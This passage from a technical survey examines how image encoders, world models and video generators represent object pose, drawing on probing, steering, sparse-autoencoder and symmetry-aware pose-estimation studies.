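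*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) measured how well DINOv3's summary vector encodes position, using 10,000 pictures from each of two simulated worlds. Linear probes recovered 12 position variables with an average R² of 0.88. An untrained copy of the network reached 0.66 with a well-chosen penalty on the probe's weights, so most of that score doesn't depend on training. The results for the positions of animals in the scenes are better evidence of learning. With a fixed penalty, the untrained network's R² for these positions was at most 0.31, while the trained network scored at least 0.76 on every position variable. The paper reports that a gap for the animals remained after the penalty was tuned.

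Viewpoint is harder to test, because a probe can often predict it from simple measurements such as the size of an object's outline. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) tests for this with pictures of two objects, adjusting the camera so that their centers always fall on the same two pixels. The probe takes the patch vectors at the two centers and uses weighted sums of their entries to predict the cosine and sine of the angle from which the camera views the pair.

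Ding fitted each probe on some camera positions and tested it on new scenes viewed from inside and outside the range of those positions. For comparison, Ding gave a small neural network direct measurements of the objects' outlines and shadows. The table shows the average error in degrees. Guessing would give an average error of 90 degrees.

| Source of the readout | Spheres, within range | Spheres, outside | Scanned objects, within range | Scanned objects, outside |
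|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 10.4 | 47.5 |
| CLIP | 2.6 | 8.0 | 24.5 | 56.1 |
| SigLIP | 3.0 | 7.5 | 21.4 | 46.5 |
| MAE | 2.1 | 6.2 | 11.9 | 21.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator | 2.1 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 14.4 |
| Measured outlines and shadows | 2.4 | 63.4 | 49.4 | 42.2 |

For spheres within the probe's training range, the outline measurements are as good as any encoder, so a low error there is little evidence of what an encoder has learned. Outside that range, the encoders still work but the measurements fail. This is good evidence that the encoders' features organize viewpoint in a way that isn't limited to the probe's training examples, although the encoders' own training may have included similar viewpoints.

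The results were much less encouraging for scanned household objects, where DINOv2's error outside the range was slightly larger than that of the outline measurements. Cylinders also caused large errors, 55 degrees for DINOv2, perhaps because the visible part of a cylinder's top changes with the camera's height as well as its direction. Every test position outside the range had an unfamiliar height for its direction, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

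Ding also tested whether different scenes share the same directions in the embedding. For spheres, the difference between the two objects' vectors traced a loop in a plane as the camera circled them, and the plane was the same in every scene. After subtracting each camera path's average, this plane explained 69% of the variance in DINOv2's features on new scenes, 54% in CLIP's and 41% in SigLIP's. For scanned objects, each pair had its own plane in every model.

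In the earlier disagreement about whether different classes share pose directions, the results for scanned objects are evidence against the strong version, in which viewpoint moves every object's embedding in the same way. They don't rule out a weaker version, because a single linear readout of DINOv2 was still accurate to within about 10 degrees on new pairs at familiar camera positions. Such a readout can work even if the angle accounts for only a small part of the total variation, as long as some of its effect on the embeddings is consistent. The angle in this experiment is that of the line between two objects, not the direction either object faces, so the result is only indirect evidence about reading a mug's orientation.

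### Comparing views without a probe

In *PoseBench*, Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026) studied the orientation of single objects without training a probe. They rendered each of 125 objects from 162 known viewpoints, then ranked the renderings by how well their patch vectors matched those of a new picture. An encoder did well if the best matches showed the object at nearly the right rotation. For symmetrical objects, they accepted any rotation that looks identical to the right one, which avoids the problem with the cube's yaw in the world-model tests.

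In a comparison of 31 versions of encoders from 10 families, similarity between embeddings broadly reflected similarity in rotation. The middle layers worked best for rendered pictures, and deeper layers did better as the pictures became more varied. Ding's best readouts from DINOv2 and CLIP likewise came from about two thirds of the way through the networks. Model size mattered less than the training recipe. On real photographs, the smallest DINOv3, with 21 million parameters, beat the largest DINOv2, with 1.1 billion.

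Yeasmin and colleagues then blended each rendering's score with the scores of renderings at nearby rotations, giving these neighbors a weight of 20%. For rendered queries, this reduced the share of top-five matches that were more than 90 degrees off by about 18%. Blending helps when neighboring rotations tend to get similar scores, so this suggests that many of the bad matches came from local noise in scores that otherwise varied fairly smoothly with rotation. The gain was less reliable when something else hid most of the object.

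Encoders also differ in how well they recognize an object's parts from new viewpoints. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), DINOv3 did best, followed by DINOv2 and the original DINO, while SigLIP2 did much worse. SigLIP2 is trained to match images with captions, which may do less to make a network keep local detail consistent, though captions sometimes mention orientation.

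### Can one linear map turn the object?

An image encoder's summary vector changes when an object turns. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, rotated pictures of letters and found that the similarity between the original and rotated embeddings fell most for DINOv2 and less for SigLIP. This drop does not show that the embedding depends on orientation in a simple way.

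Lyu, Liu and Yan (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning*, proposed a demanding standard for such a form. For every movement g there should be a matrix ρ(g) that turns the embedding of any image I into the embedding of the moved scene:

E(g·I) = ρ(g)E(I).

Performing two movements in a row must correspond to multiplying their matrices. The embedding (cos θ, sin θ) of a heading meets this standard, because a fixed 2×2 matrix adds 30 degrees to every heading. Lyu and colleagues argue that a vision transformer can't meet it for three-dimensional rotations. Their argument has four steps:

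1. Some groups of movements are solvable, which means that they break down into layers of movements that commute. Shifts in a plane commute, and combinations of shifts and turns in a plane break down into two such layers. Three-dimensional rotations do not break down this way. They include the 60 rotations of an icosahedron, which form a non-solvable group.
2. The word problem for a group is to decide whether a sequence of N movements brings everything back to where it started. For a finite non-solvable group, this is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, whose circuits can get deeper as N grows.
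3. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, whose circuits have a fixed depth. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹.
4. An encoder that met the standard would give the right embedding after any sequence of rotations. Lyu and colleagues infer that it would have to solve the word problem, which a transformer can't do if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹.

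The fourth step has a serious gap because the encoder receives only one picture of the object in its final orientation, not the sequence of rotations that produced it. Using the encoder to solve the word problem would require first combining the rotations to make that picture, which is the hard part of the computation. The encoder only needs to recognize the current orientation. If it output the nine entries of the object's rotation matrix, it would meet the standard exactly, however many turns had led to that orientation. For the 60 rotations of an icosahedron, a lookup table with 60 entries would be enough.

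Lyu and colleagues also tested DINOv2. For each movement, they used 3,000 pairs of pictures, one from before the movement and one from after, and fitted a linear map from the first picture's summary vector to the second's. They also fitted a map restricted to rotations and reflections of the embedding, which preserve distances.

| Movement | R², any linear map | R², rotation or reflection only |
|---|---|---|
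| Shifting the object in the picture | 0.71 to 0.80 | −0.06 to 0.51 |
| Turning it in the picture plane | 0.43 to 0.45 | 0.17 to 0.31 |
| Turning it out of the plane | 0.27 to 0.36 | −0.25 to 0.02 |

The theorem would not explain these numbers even if its proof were sound. Each test uses a single movement, so there is no long sequence to combine. Repeated turns about one axis commute, whether or not the axis points at the camera, so no row of the table involves a non-solvable group. In-plane turns are an easy case under the paper's classification, yet with an unrestricted linear map they score much closer to out-of-plane turns than to shifts.

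Two more ordinary explanations fit the results better. Turning an object out of the plane hides some surfaces and reveals others, so more of the image changes. Each output of the linear maps also had 768 weights and a constant to fit from only about 2,400 training pairs. For roughly Gaussian features, fitting that many weights to so few pairs by ordinary least squares raises the test error by about 47%. With unlimited data, an R² of 0.32 would therefore become about 0.54, and 0.45 would become about 0.63.

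Orientation can also be easy to read from an embedding that scores low. For example, a linear probe recovers the heading vector perfectly from the embedding (cos θ, sin θ, cos 3θ). After a turn of 30 degrees, the third component becomes −sin 3θ, which is uncorrelated with all three original components. The best linear map therefore predicts the first two components exactly and the third not at all, for an R² of 0.67. If the third component were three times as large, the R² would be 0.18. The test measures how well a linear map predicts the entire embedding after the turn, whereas a pose probe needs only a few directions that are linearly predictable.

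Lyu and colleagues also applied the fitted maps repeatedly to predict the embedding after up to 20 movements. DINOv2's error, as a share of the variance, was 0.09 after five shifts and 0.19 after 20. For three-dimensional rotations, it was 0.60 after five and 0.75 after 20, so most of the gap between shifts and rotations was present after five steps. Larger models did only slightly better, and convolutional networks showed the same pattern. The result is a reason not to plan rotations by multiplying matrices in these embeddings, but the errors seem to accumulate from poor single-step maps. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion from layer-by-layer tests of CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and a standard vision transformer.

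### Why many local vectors work better than one

The same family of encoders supports accurate pose estimation when a program uses the patch vectors separately. Rafiaei and Greenspan (2026), in *Back to the Feature*, estimate all six degrees of freedom for objects that their system has never seen, with a frozen DINOv3 and no further training. The system needs a 3D model of the object and works as follows:

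1. Render the model from 162 viewpoints, with 12 rotations of each picture, to make 1,944 reference views. For every patch, store its vector and the 3D point on the object that it shows.
2. Find the object in the photograph, average its patch vectors into a single vector, and use this to choose a varied set of similar reference views.
3. Match individual patches in the photograph to patches in those views. Each match pairs a pixel with a 3D point on the object.
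4. Compute the rotation and translation that best project the 3D points onto their pixels, discarding matches that disagree with the majority.
5. Render the object near the estimated pose, and repeat the matching to refine it.

Average recall is a score out of 100 that combines several measures of pose error. On the seven main datasets of the BOP benchmark, it was 40.7 without the last step and 56.4 with it. This was the best result for a method that uses only color images and requires no training, and it beat some methods trained specifically for pose estimation, including GigaPose and GenFlow.

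This system can recover an object's pose without any component of the embedding containing it. A patch vector needs to identify a part of the object, such as the top of a mug's handle, and the patch's place in the grid shows where that part is in the photograph. The geometric calculation in step 4 then recovers the pose. The ideal patch vector for this purpose would stay the same however the mug moved, so a probe could not recover the pose from the vector's values alone.

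Averaging the patch vectors loses the patches' arrangement. If each vector identified a part regardless of its orientation, rotating the photograph by 90 degrees would leave the average unchanged, because the same parts would still be visible. The geometric calculation would recover the rotation exactly, because it also uses the pixel positions of the parts. Real patch vectors change somewhat with orientation, so the average is still good enough for the rough search for similar reference views in step 2. The precise pose comes from the arrangement of the patches.

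Augmentations may help create these local vectors. Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026), in *Two Global Crops Suffice*, retrained DINO-style networks with parts of the recipe removed, then measured how often patch vectors matched a point on one object to the corresponding point on another of the same kind. Training on two large crops of each image gave 31.2%. The score fell to 20.1% when the two copies had different colors but showed the same crop, and to 7.3% when the crops came from two different images of the same class. Adding a task of predicting hidden patches to the full recipe raised the score from 32.0% to 42.5%, but that task alone gave only 6.8%. A plausible explanation is that a network can match two displaced crops more easily if it recognizes the same parts in both. Cropping would then remove position information from the summary vector while making the patch vectors more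 useful for identifying object parts.

The patches also retain some spatial information. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Into the Rabbit Hull* that information about a patch's location occupies about two dimensions in DINOv2's later layers, and that probes for depth rely on three families of visual cues to distance. A pose program already has each patch's location, but depth information could help it estimate the object's distance and tilt.

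The success of these systems shows that a general encoder keeps enough information to compute pose, given a 3D model and a geometric solver. This is evidence for the weakest grade of correspondence, applied to the whole grid of patches. Someone who searched the numbers in the summary vector for the mug's angle might still find nothing useful.

### Single neurons and networks in visual cortex

Image encoders can be compared with the brain, which has to guide reaching for objects as well as recognize them. DiCarlo and Cox argued that populations of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex (IT) preserve information about pose along with identity. Whether each neuron there corresponds to a single variable, as each component does in a component-aligned embedding, is a separate question.

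In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (2021), Irina Higgins and colleagues trained a β-VAE, which tends to put independent variables in separate components, on pictures of faces. They compared its components with the responses of single neurons in a part of macaque IT that specializes in faces. Individual components of the β-VAE matched individual neurons more closely than those of other models, including deep classifiers and a hand-built model of face perception. From the responses of only a handful of neurons, the β-VAE could also reconstruct faces that were not in its training data.

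One-to-one matches are informative because they depend on the choice of axes. If the β-VAE's embedding were rotated, weighted sums of its components could predict the neurons just as well, but the individual matches would disappear. The result suggests that these neurons and the β-VAE tend to use similar axes. But the paper's examples of matched variables include age and gender, which describe appearance, so the result is weaker evidence about how the brain encodes the pose of ordinary objects.

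In *Vision CNNs Trained to Estimate Spatial Latents Learned Similar Ventral-Stream-Aligned Representations* (December 2024), Yudi Xie and colleagues trained convolutional networks on computer-generated images, some to estimate spatial variables such as an object's position and pose, and others to name its category. Networks trained on a few spatial variables predicted responses in the ventral stream, the brain's recognition pathway, about as well as networks trained on hundreds of categories. The two kinds of network also had similar internal representations, especially in the early and middle layers.

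Variety in the training images partly explains this result. When objects appeared in many poses, networks trained only on categories also came to represent pose, and networks trained on spatial variables also came to represent other properties. This is evidence against the prediction that classifiers discard pose, at least before their final layers. It also means that a good fit between a classifier and the brain is weak evidence that the brain's recognition pathway evolved only to classify. A fit based on weighted sums of network components also cannot show that single components match single neurons.

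In May 2026, researchers warned of another weakness in similarity analyses, which compare the distances between embeddings of many pictures with the distances between the brain's responses to them. Symmetries in the set of pictures can make the results misleading. For example, suppose the set consists of one picture rotated in its plane in even steps of 10 degrees. The pixel difference between any two copies depends only on the angle between them, so each row of the table of distances is a shifted copy of the row above. The main directions of variation in such a table are always sines and cosines of the angle. Raw pixels can therefore form a ring, and a network and a group of neurons can appear to share a code for orientation entirely because of the choice of pictures. Running the same analysis on the raw pixels would reveal this.

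## Changing the embedding to see whether the network uses it

A probe can decode a variable from an embedding even when the rest of the network does not use that variable. An intervention tests directly whether the network uses it. Researchers alter the embedding, pass it to the network's later layers, and measure how the output changes.

Suppose a world model embeds a picture of a mug and a bowl. A researcher edits the embedding to move the mug 5 cm to the left, then looks at the predicted picture. If the mug is 5 cm further left and nothing else has changed, the later layers use the edited part of the embedding as the mug's position. If nothing has moved, either they do not use that part or the edit was poor. If the mug has also changed color, the edit affected more than position.

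To test whether a network uses a variable, the output after an edit has to come from the network itself. DSReg's editing test looked up recorded images with embeddings similar to the edited one, so it didn't test whether any later layer uses the variables. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) edits a video encoder's internal states and runs its remaining layers. This changes predictions about whether a scene is physically possible, but the encoder doesn't produce video, so we can't see how the edit would change the scene.

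### A car in a valley

Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, demonstrated a more complete test in May 2026. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes the test for general readers, and *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager et al., 2026) gives the details.

The task is mountain car, in which a car must roll back and forth to gain enough speed to leave a valley. The model predicts the next picture from the current one and an action (push left, push right or do nothing). Its encoder turns a 128-by-128-pixel picture into an embedding of 64 numbers. A recurrent network combines the embedding with the action and a memory of earlier steps, and a decoder computes how the next picture will differ from the current one.

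The researchers recorded 100 drives and divided the car's range of positions, from −1.2 to 0.6, into 100 bins. They averaged the embeddings in each bin and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Nearby positions are close together along the curve, but the curve bends into a loop. Its ends almost meet because pictures of the car at the left wall (−1.2) and near the goal (0.4) have similar embeddings.

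They then moved an embedding from position −0.4 to position 0.4 in 20 steps. If s(p) is the point on the curve for position p, and t goes from 0 to 1, the two paths they compared are

along the curve: s(−0.4 + 0.8t)

in a straight line: (1−t) s(−0.4) + t s(0.4).

The midpoint of the curve is the usual embedding for a car at position 0, while the midpoint of the straight line is the average of two embeddings and may not resemble the embedding of any picture.

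Edits along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill in the decoded pictures. Straight-line edits made it blur or appear in an ambiguous place, then jump to its destination. Goodfire describes "voids" in the embedding space where the output is garbled. It also reports that some straight lines cross another part of the curve, which makes the car "teleport" to the position stored there.

The decoded pictures are good evidence that the later layers use the curve as the car's position. They are a weak test of side effects, because little else in the scene can change. The paper's main statistic is that distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.996 with distances in the model's "behavior", compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. This adds less than it seems to, because for this model the researchers computed "behavior" from how close an embedding was to reference points on the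 same curve, which partly builds in the high correlation.

### Easy to read but hard to edit

A linear probe recovered the car's position from these embeddings with an R² of about 0.95, even though straight-line edits failed. A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose a network stores a position x between 0 and 1 as

(0.1x, cos 2πx, sin 2πx).

A linear probe can recover x exactly by multiplying the first component by 10. But most of the variation is in the other two components, which go once around a circle as x goes from 0 to 1. The embeddings for x = 0 and x = 1 are therefore only 0.1 apart, while those for x = 0 and x = 0.5 are 2 apart. The straight line from the embedding for x = 0 to the one for x = 0.5 passes through the center of the circle, where there are no embeddings.

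Editing along the probe's direction doesn't help either. Adding 0.05 to the first component at x = 0 changes the probe's output to 0.5, but the other components still encode x = 0. If the later layers use the circle, the car won't move, even though the position was linearly decodable and the edit changed the probe's output as intended.

Editing an object's heading raises a related problem even in the simplest format, (cos θ, sin θ), because the correct direction for an edit depends on the current heading. Adding (0, 0.5) to a heading of 0° turns it to about 27°. At 90° the same edit only makes the vector longer, and at 180° it turns the object the opposite way, to about 153°. No fixed steering vector turns the object left from every heading, so an edit that stays on the unit circle has to rotate the heading vector instead.

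### Straight and curved edits in a language model

Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, also published on May 7, 2026, gives a similar demonstration with the days of the week. When the language model Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, the days form a loop in its embeddings. The model outputs a probability for each possible word, so the researchers could measure the effects of an edit without a probe.

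When Wurgaft and colleagues steered from Monday to Friday along the loop, the probability moved through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Steering in a straight line gave noisier results and shifted probability toward words that aren't weekdays. Averaged over pairs of days, a score of how far the outputs strayed from the model's normal answers was 0.34 for edits along the loop and 0.93 for straight ones.

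The curved and straight edits differed in more than shape. The curved edits changed only 64 directions of the model's internal state, while the straight edits replaced the whole state with a mixture of averages. Some of the damage from the straight edits may therefore come from losing the other information in that state.

A test in the reverse direction is more convincing. The researchers started with a straight path and adjusted it until the model's outputs passed through the weekdays in order. The adjusted path bent toward the loop and matched it with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

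They also tested two variables at once by using a prompt to teach the model an imaginary 5 by 5 grid with a word at each point. Steering along one axis of the fitted surface moved the predicted location along that axis and hardly changed the other coordinate. Someone editing object positions would want this kind of control, although this experiment used a grid of words.

### Edits outside the range the network has seen

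An edit can produce an embedding unlike those the network was trained on, and the network's output can then be almost anything. So we can't conclude from a garbled picture that the network lacks the variable, or from a dramatic change that the edit changed that variable.

A straight line between two embeddings can leave the range of typical embeddings even when the embeddings don't form an obvious curve. LeWorldModel's regularizer pushes the 192 components of each embedding toward independent standard Gaussians. If it fully succeeded, nearly all embeddings would have a length close to √192, or 13.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The midpoint between two unrelated embeddings would have a length of about √96, or 9.8, which is nearly six standard deviations below the typical length.

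An edit can also give plausible outputs while changing a second variable. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes edits to a language model's prediction of a number, where the prediction is a bell curve. Moving the embedding in a straight line to shift the average from 300 toward 700 made the bell curve too wide at 500. Following the curved path formed by the embeddings kept the width about right. In *Curveball Steering* (2026), which used artificial data on spheres, the advantage of nonlinear edits over straight-line edits grew with the curvature.

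### How sparse autoencoders split a curve

Researchers can fit a curve to car positions only if they know the car's position in each picture. Without such labels, they often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to do sparse coding. Its features are directions in the embedding space, and their weights usually can't be negative.

An SAE could represent the heading (cos θ, sin θ) exactly with four features that point right, up, left and down, using at most two at a time. It could also use twelve features spaced 30 degrees apart and pick the nearest one, which is never off by more than 15 degrees. The second option is less accurate but needs only one active feature, so strong pressure for sparsity favors it. Someone inspecting the twelve features one by one would find, for example, "handle on the left" and "handle toward the camera", with nothing to indicate that these are values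 of a single angle.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* calls the twelve-feature arrangement shattering and the four-feature one compact capture. In real networks, Goodfire found an intermediate arrangement, dilution, where features cover overlapping regions of different sizes. In one language model, a curve of words ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore" was spread over 23 features, whose automatic labels included words beginning with "Hor", statistical correlation and the sides of triangles. Goodfire recovered whole curves by grouping features whose activity was statistically related, so the information wasn't lost, but a search for a single "angle" feature would have missed it.

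In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun avoid much of this splitting with a method that switches groups of directions on and off together. They applied it to InceptionV1, an older image classifier with neurons that respond to curved lines at particular angles. Single neurons and SAE features each covered part of the range of angles, while one group represented the full rotation continuously. Some of the group's components repeated every 360 degrees and others every 180 degrees or less. Similar faster-repeating components may have helped the linear probe for the block's angle in LeWorldModel.

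### Changing motion in generated video

Large video generators allow a stronger test than encoders because editing their internal states can visibly change the video. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, edited three models that generate video by gradually removing noise. They fitted linear probes for which way a ball was rolling, then pushed the internal states toward the probe's direction for "right" during the first quarter of noise removal. They used 52 random starting points from which the ball normally rolled left, and classified its motion with a tracking program.

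| Change and result | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightward edit, ball rolls right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Text prompt asking for right, ball rolls right | 30% | 2% | 4% |
| Leftward edit, ball rolls right | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Leftward edit, ball still rolls left | 77% | 50% | 33% |

The rightward edit worked better than the prompt in every model, and the leftward edit never sent the ball to the right, so the direction of the edit mattered. But the edits also often did a lot of damage. The leftward edit should have left the motion unchanged, yet in 23% to 67% of cases the program could no longer classify the motion, which can happen when the picture degrades or extra objects appear.

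Kneifl and colleagues could read speed and gravity from Wan 2.1 with R² above 0.9, but they couldn't steer either. A useful edit needed a separate vector for every location and time in the video. Applying one average vector everywhere smeared the picture or panned the whole scene before the ball changed course. For quantities other than direction, 200 training videos were too few to estimate the separate vectors, so the failure doesn't show that the model doesn't use speed and gravity.

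The number of embedding dimensions edited also matters. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* that two kinds of video encoder store the direction of motion in a circular form spread over dozens of dimensions. Two numbers are enough to describe a direction, but editing only one or two of these dimensions leaves most of the representation unchanged.

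### Able to use a variable, or actually using it

Successful steering shows that a variable can control the output, but not that it normally does. In *A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a video model on videos of weights bouncing on springs, in which red weights always moved slowly and blue ones quickly. When shown a red weight moving quickly, the model often continued the video with the weight moving slowly, following its color instead of its observed movement.

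They then edited the internal states for the observed frames along only four directions. They set the size of the edit along each direction with a simple formula, based on the desired speed and the weight's position and velocity in the last observed frame. In 86% of test cases, the edit moved the frequency 75% to 125% of the way from the wrong value to the right one. The model could therefore use the correct motion, although it hadn't before the edit. To test whether the model normally uses a variable, researchers would need to remove or scramble that variable in an otherwise unedited run and see whether the prediction gets worse.

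The edit also had a side effect. Speeding up the weight shifted its future color toward blue, as the training videos would suggest.

The edit also worked only in early layers. It stopped working over a narrow range of depths, although the motion signal remained detectable through the last layer. By the depth where the edit stopped working, the network had already copied the motion information from the observed frames to the future ones. An edit that fails in a late layer is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the variable, because the network may have used it earlier.

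### Controls for the wrong object

A large enough edit will change almost any prediction, so researchers need to compare it with an irrelevant edit of the same size. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) includes several such controls. The model receives noisy measurements of two colliding objects, not images, and has an internal state of 192 numbers. Liu and Chen edited the state once to change one object's velocity, then let the model predict the next 12 steps on its own.

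Edits restricted to four directions worked in three newly trained networks, where between 71% and 100% of the edited predictions met all the criteria, including no change to variables that the edit should not affect. As expected, random edits of equal size and edits aimed at the wrong object failed.

The same approach failed the controls for specificity when Liu and Chen applied it to position, shifting one coordinate of an object by 0.05 to 0.20. Without those controls, a better prediction after the edit could have been mistaken for successful steering. Position is usually the easier variable for probes to read, so how easily a variable can be read may not predict how easily it can be edited.

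### A small test on LeWorldModel

In *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, the blogger orikabeli tried to move the pusher and the T-shaped block in LeWorldModel's version of Push-T by editing the encoder, then measured the results with MLP probes and a separately trained decoder. The test used only ten pictures and should be treated as exploratory. It didn't involve the predictor, so it shows whether an edit survives to the embedding but not whether the model's predictions use it.

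Adding a linear probe's direction moved the pusher by 60 to 340 pixels while the scene stayed coherent. Another method copied in parts of the internal state from a different picture. When used to move the pusher left, this method changed the intended variable about 5.5 times as much as other variables, but only when the block had the same angle in both pictures.

No method moved the block cleanly, since every edit that shifted it sideways moved the pusher by nearly as much. Adjusting single SAE features also failed. Of the five features that best predicted the block's vertical position, only two tracked it more closely than they tracked any other variable. Linear probing again worked in earlier layers than editing did. A probe recovered the block's horizontal position with an R² of 0.73 from the encoder's first layer, while edits became selective only in the last few of its 12 layers.

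The blogger blames the training data, in which the block moves only when the pusher pushes it. The blogger's conclusion that no edit to the finished model could separate the block from the pusher is too strong. On the same task, GOLeWM learned mostly separate slots for the two objects in one of its training runs, although its design encourages this.

Some of the overlap could also come from the choice of direction. Suppose the embedding's components are uncorrelated with variance 1, as LeWorldModel's training encourages, and the positions of the block and pusher have a correlation of 0.8. A step along the block's probe direction that moves the block by one standard deviation then moves the pusher by 0.8 standard deviations. Subtracting 0.8 times the pusher's direction from the block's gives an edit that moves only the block. But this edit has to be 1.67 times as long to move the block by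 the same amount, and it leads to a combination of positions that was rarer in training. Retraining on pictures with the block and pusher placed independently, as the blogger proposes, would reduce both problems. The same geometry applies to moving the pusher, so it doesn't explain why the pusher was easier to move than the block.

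## When the image does not determine the pose

The tests so far compared an embedding with one true pose per image. But many images are compatible with several poses, and no readout can recover a pose that the image doesn't determine. An embedding of such an image can correspond to a single guess, the visible part of the pose, or a belief (a probability distribution over possible states of the scene given the observations), and testing for each requires a different probe.

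### Where the ambiguity comes from

A symmetrical object looks the same in different poses. Such objects are common, especially in factories. In *Towards Symmetry-sensitive Pose Estimation*, Kriegler, Beleznai and Gelautz (2026) inspected two datasets by eye and counted 27 symmetrical shapes among the 30 industrial parts in T-LESS and 14 among the 21 household objects in YCB-V. Printed labels distinguish the poses of about half of those household objects.

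Self-occlusion, in which an object hides part of itself, depends on the viewpoint. The mug whose handle is out of sight is an example.

Noise and limited resolution make nearby poses hard to distinguish. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels photographs a car known to be 1.5 m tall. At 15 m the car is 100 pixels tall in the image, and an error of one pixel changes the estimated distance by about 0.15 m. At 150 m it is 10 pixels tall, and the same error changes the estimate by about 15 m.

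Even an image from a perfect camera doesn't determine the car's distance if its size is unknown, because a small car nearby can look the same as a large one far away.

### Averaging the headings of a square block

Suppose a camera looks down on a plain square block. Headings of 10°, 100°, 190° and 280° all give the same picture. A probe trained with squared error learns to output the average label for each picture. If the labels are raw angles, that average is 145°, which is halfway between 100° and 190° and so as far from a correct answer as possible.

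The four heading vectors (cos θ, sin θ) are (0.98, 0.17), (−0.17, 0.98), (−0.98, −0.17) and (0.17, −0.98), and their average is (0, 0). The average is the same for any starting angle, so the probe outputs (0, 0) for every picture and gets an R² of zero, even though the directions of the block's sides are clearly visible.

Multiplying the angle by four solves this. The four headings become 40°, 400°, 760° and 1120°, which all equal 40° after removing full turns. The vector (cos 4θ, sin 4θ) is therefore (0.77, 0.64) for all four, and dividing 40° by four recovers the heading up to a multiple of a quarter turn. The vector also changes continuously as the block turns. A block at 91° looks like one at 1° and has the same vector, which is close to that of a block at 89°. These two quantities would therefore have been a fairer target for the cube's yaw in the world-model tests.

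Kriegler and colleagues generalize the method to several axes, multiplying the angle about each axis by the object's degree of symmetry about that axis. Networks trained on this representation scored higher than the same networks trained on rotation matrices, quaternions or the six-number version. The score did not count every symmetrically equivalent pose as correct, which suits a representation based on one standard pose. The method covers only fixed symmetries, so it does not work for a mug whose handle is sometimes visible.

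A cube that can rotate freely has 24 orientations that look alike, and the average of their rotation matrices is zero. But all 24 give the same function of direction v, (a·v)⁴ + (b·v)⁴ + (c·v)⁴, where a, b and c are the directions of the cube's three axes, because the sum doesn't change when the axes swap places or reverse. Squares in place of fourth powers would not distinguish any poses, because their sum is 1 for every unit vector v and every orientation of the cube.

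Averaging over the plausible poses also makes the output of networks trained with pose labels inaccurate. *Implicit-PDF* (Murphy, Esteves and colleagues, 2021) examined networks that output one orientation for pictures of bathtubs. Many bathtubs look almost the same after half a turn, and the networks' predictions tended to be about 90° from both plausible orientations.

The length of the average heading vector contains some information about uncertainty. If a mug's handle could be anywhere within 40° of directly behind the mug, the average vector points backward and has a length of 0.92. A wider range would make it shorter. But a length of zero could mean that the heading is unknown or that it is one of four exact values. A robot arm could grip the block reliably in the second case but not in the first.

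### A toy car or a real one

An object of height H at distance Z has a height in the picture of

h = fH/Z,

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a car 100 pixels tall could be a 0.1 m toy at a distance of 1 m or a 1.5 m car at 15 m. The picture determines only the ratio H/Z, which is 0.1 in both cases.

If the background gives no clues and both explanations are equally likely, the belief assigns 50% to "toy at 1 m" and 50% to "real car at 15 m". Separate readouts would give a 50% chance of a toy and a 50% chance that the distance is 1 m. Both are correct, but they omit the connection between class and distance. Treating them as independent would give 25% to each of four combinations, including a toy at 15 m, which would be 7 pixels tall, and a real car at 1 m, which would be 1,500 pixels tall. A distance probe trained with squared error would output 8 m, although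 neither explanation has a car at that distance.

The missing connection matters when new evidence arrives. If the camera moves 10 cm sideways, an object at 1 m shifts by 100 pixels and one at 15 m by about 7. A shift of 100 pixels therefore shows that the car is 1 m away, and the joint belief then implies that it is a toy. With only the separate readouts, the chance of a toy would stay at 50%.

Similar cases occur in photographs. *Image to Sphere* (Klee, Biza and colleagues, 2023) shows a boat that could be either long and approaching the camera or shorter and heading right, so its shape and orientation are jointly uncertain. *SpyroPose* (Haugaard, Hagelskjær and Iversen, 2023) shows a partly hidden industrial part with two plausible orientations, each at a different distance. A description that treats position and orientation separately can't represent which distance goes with which orientation.

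A network could preserve the relation between H and Z by storing the ratio H/Z, which the image determines, along with an estimate of the overall scale. This code is efficient, but neither the ratio nor the scale estimate is the distance itself.

### Distributions over rotations

Pose estimators have traditionally represented uncertainty about orientation with the Bingham distribution. It gives the unit quaternion q a probability density proportional to exp(qᵀAq), where A is a symmetric 4×4 matrix that a network can output. Because q appears twice in the product, the density is the same for q and −q, which represent the same rotation.

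A Bingham distribution usually has a single peak. When the two largest eigenvalues of its parameter matrix A are equal, it has a ridge of equally likely poses covering a full turn about one axis. This suits a cone, but a cube looks the same in 24 orientations and needs a separate peak for each. Researchers can add several Bingham distributions together, but the components often converge to the same peak during training. The constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1 is also hard to compute, so some methods look it up in a large table.

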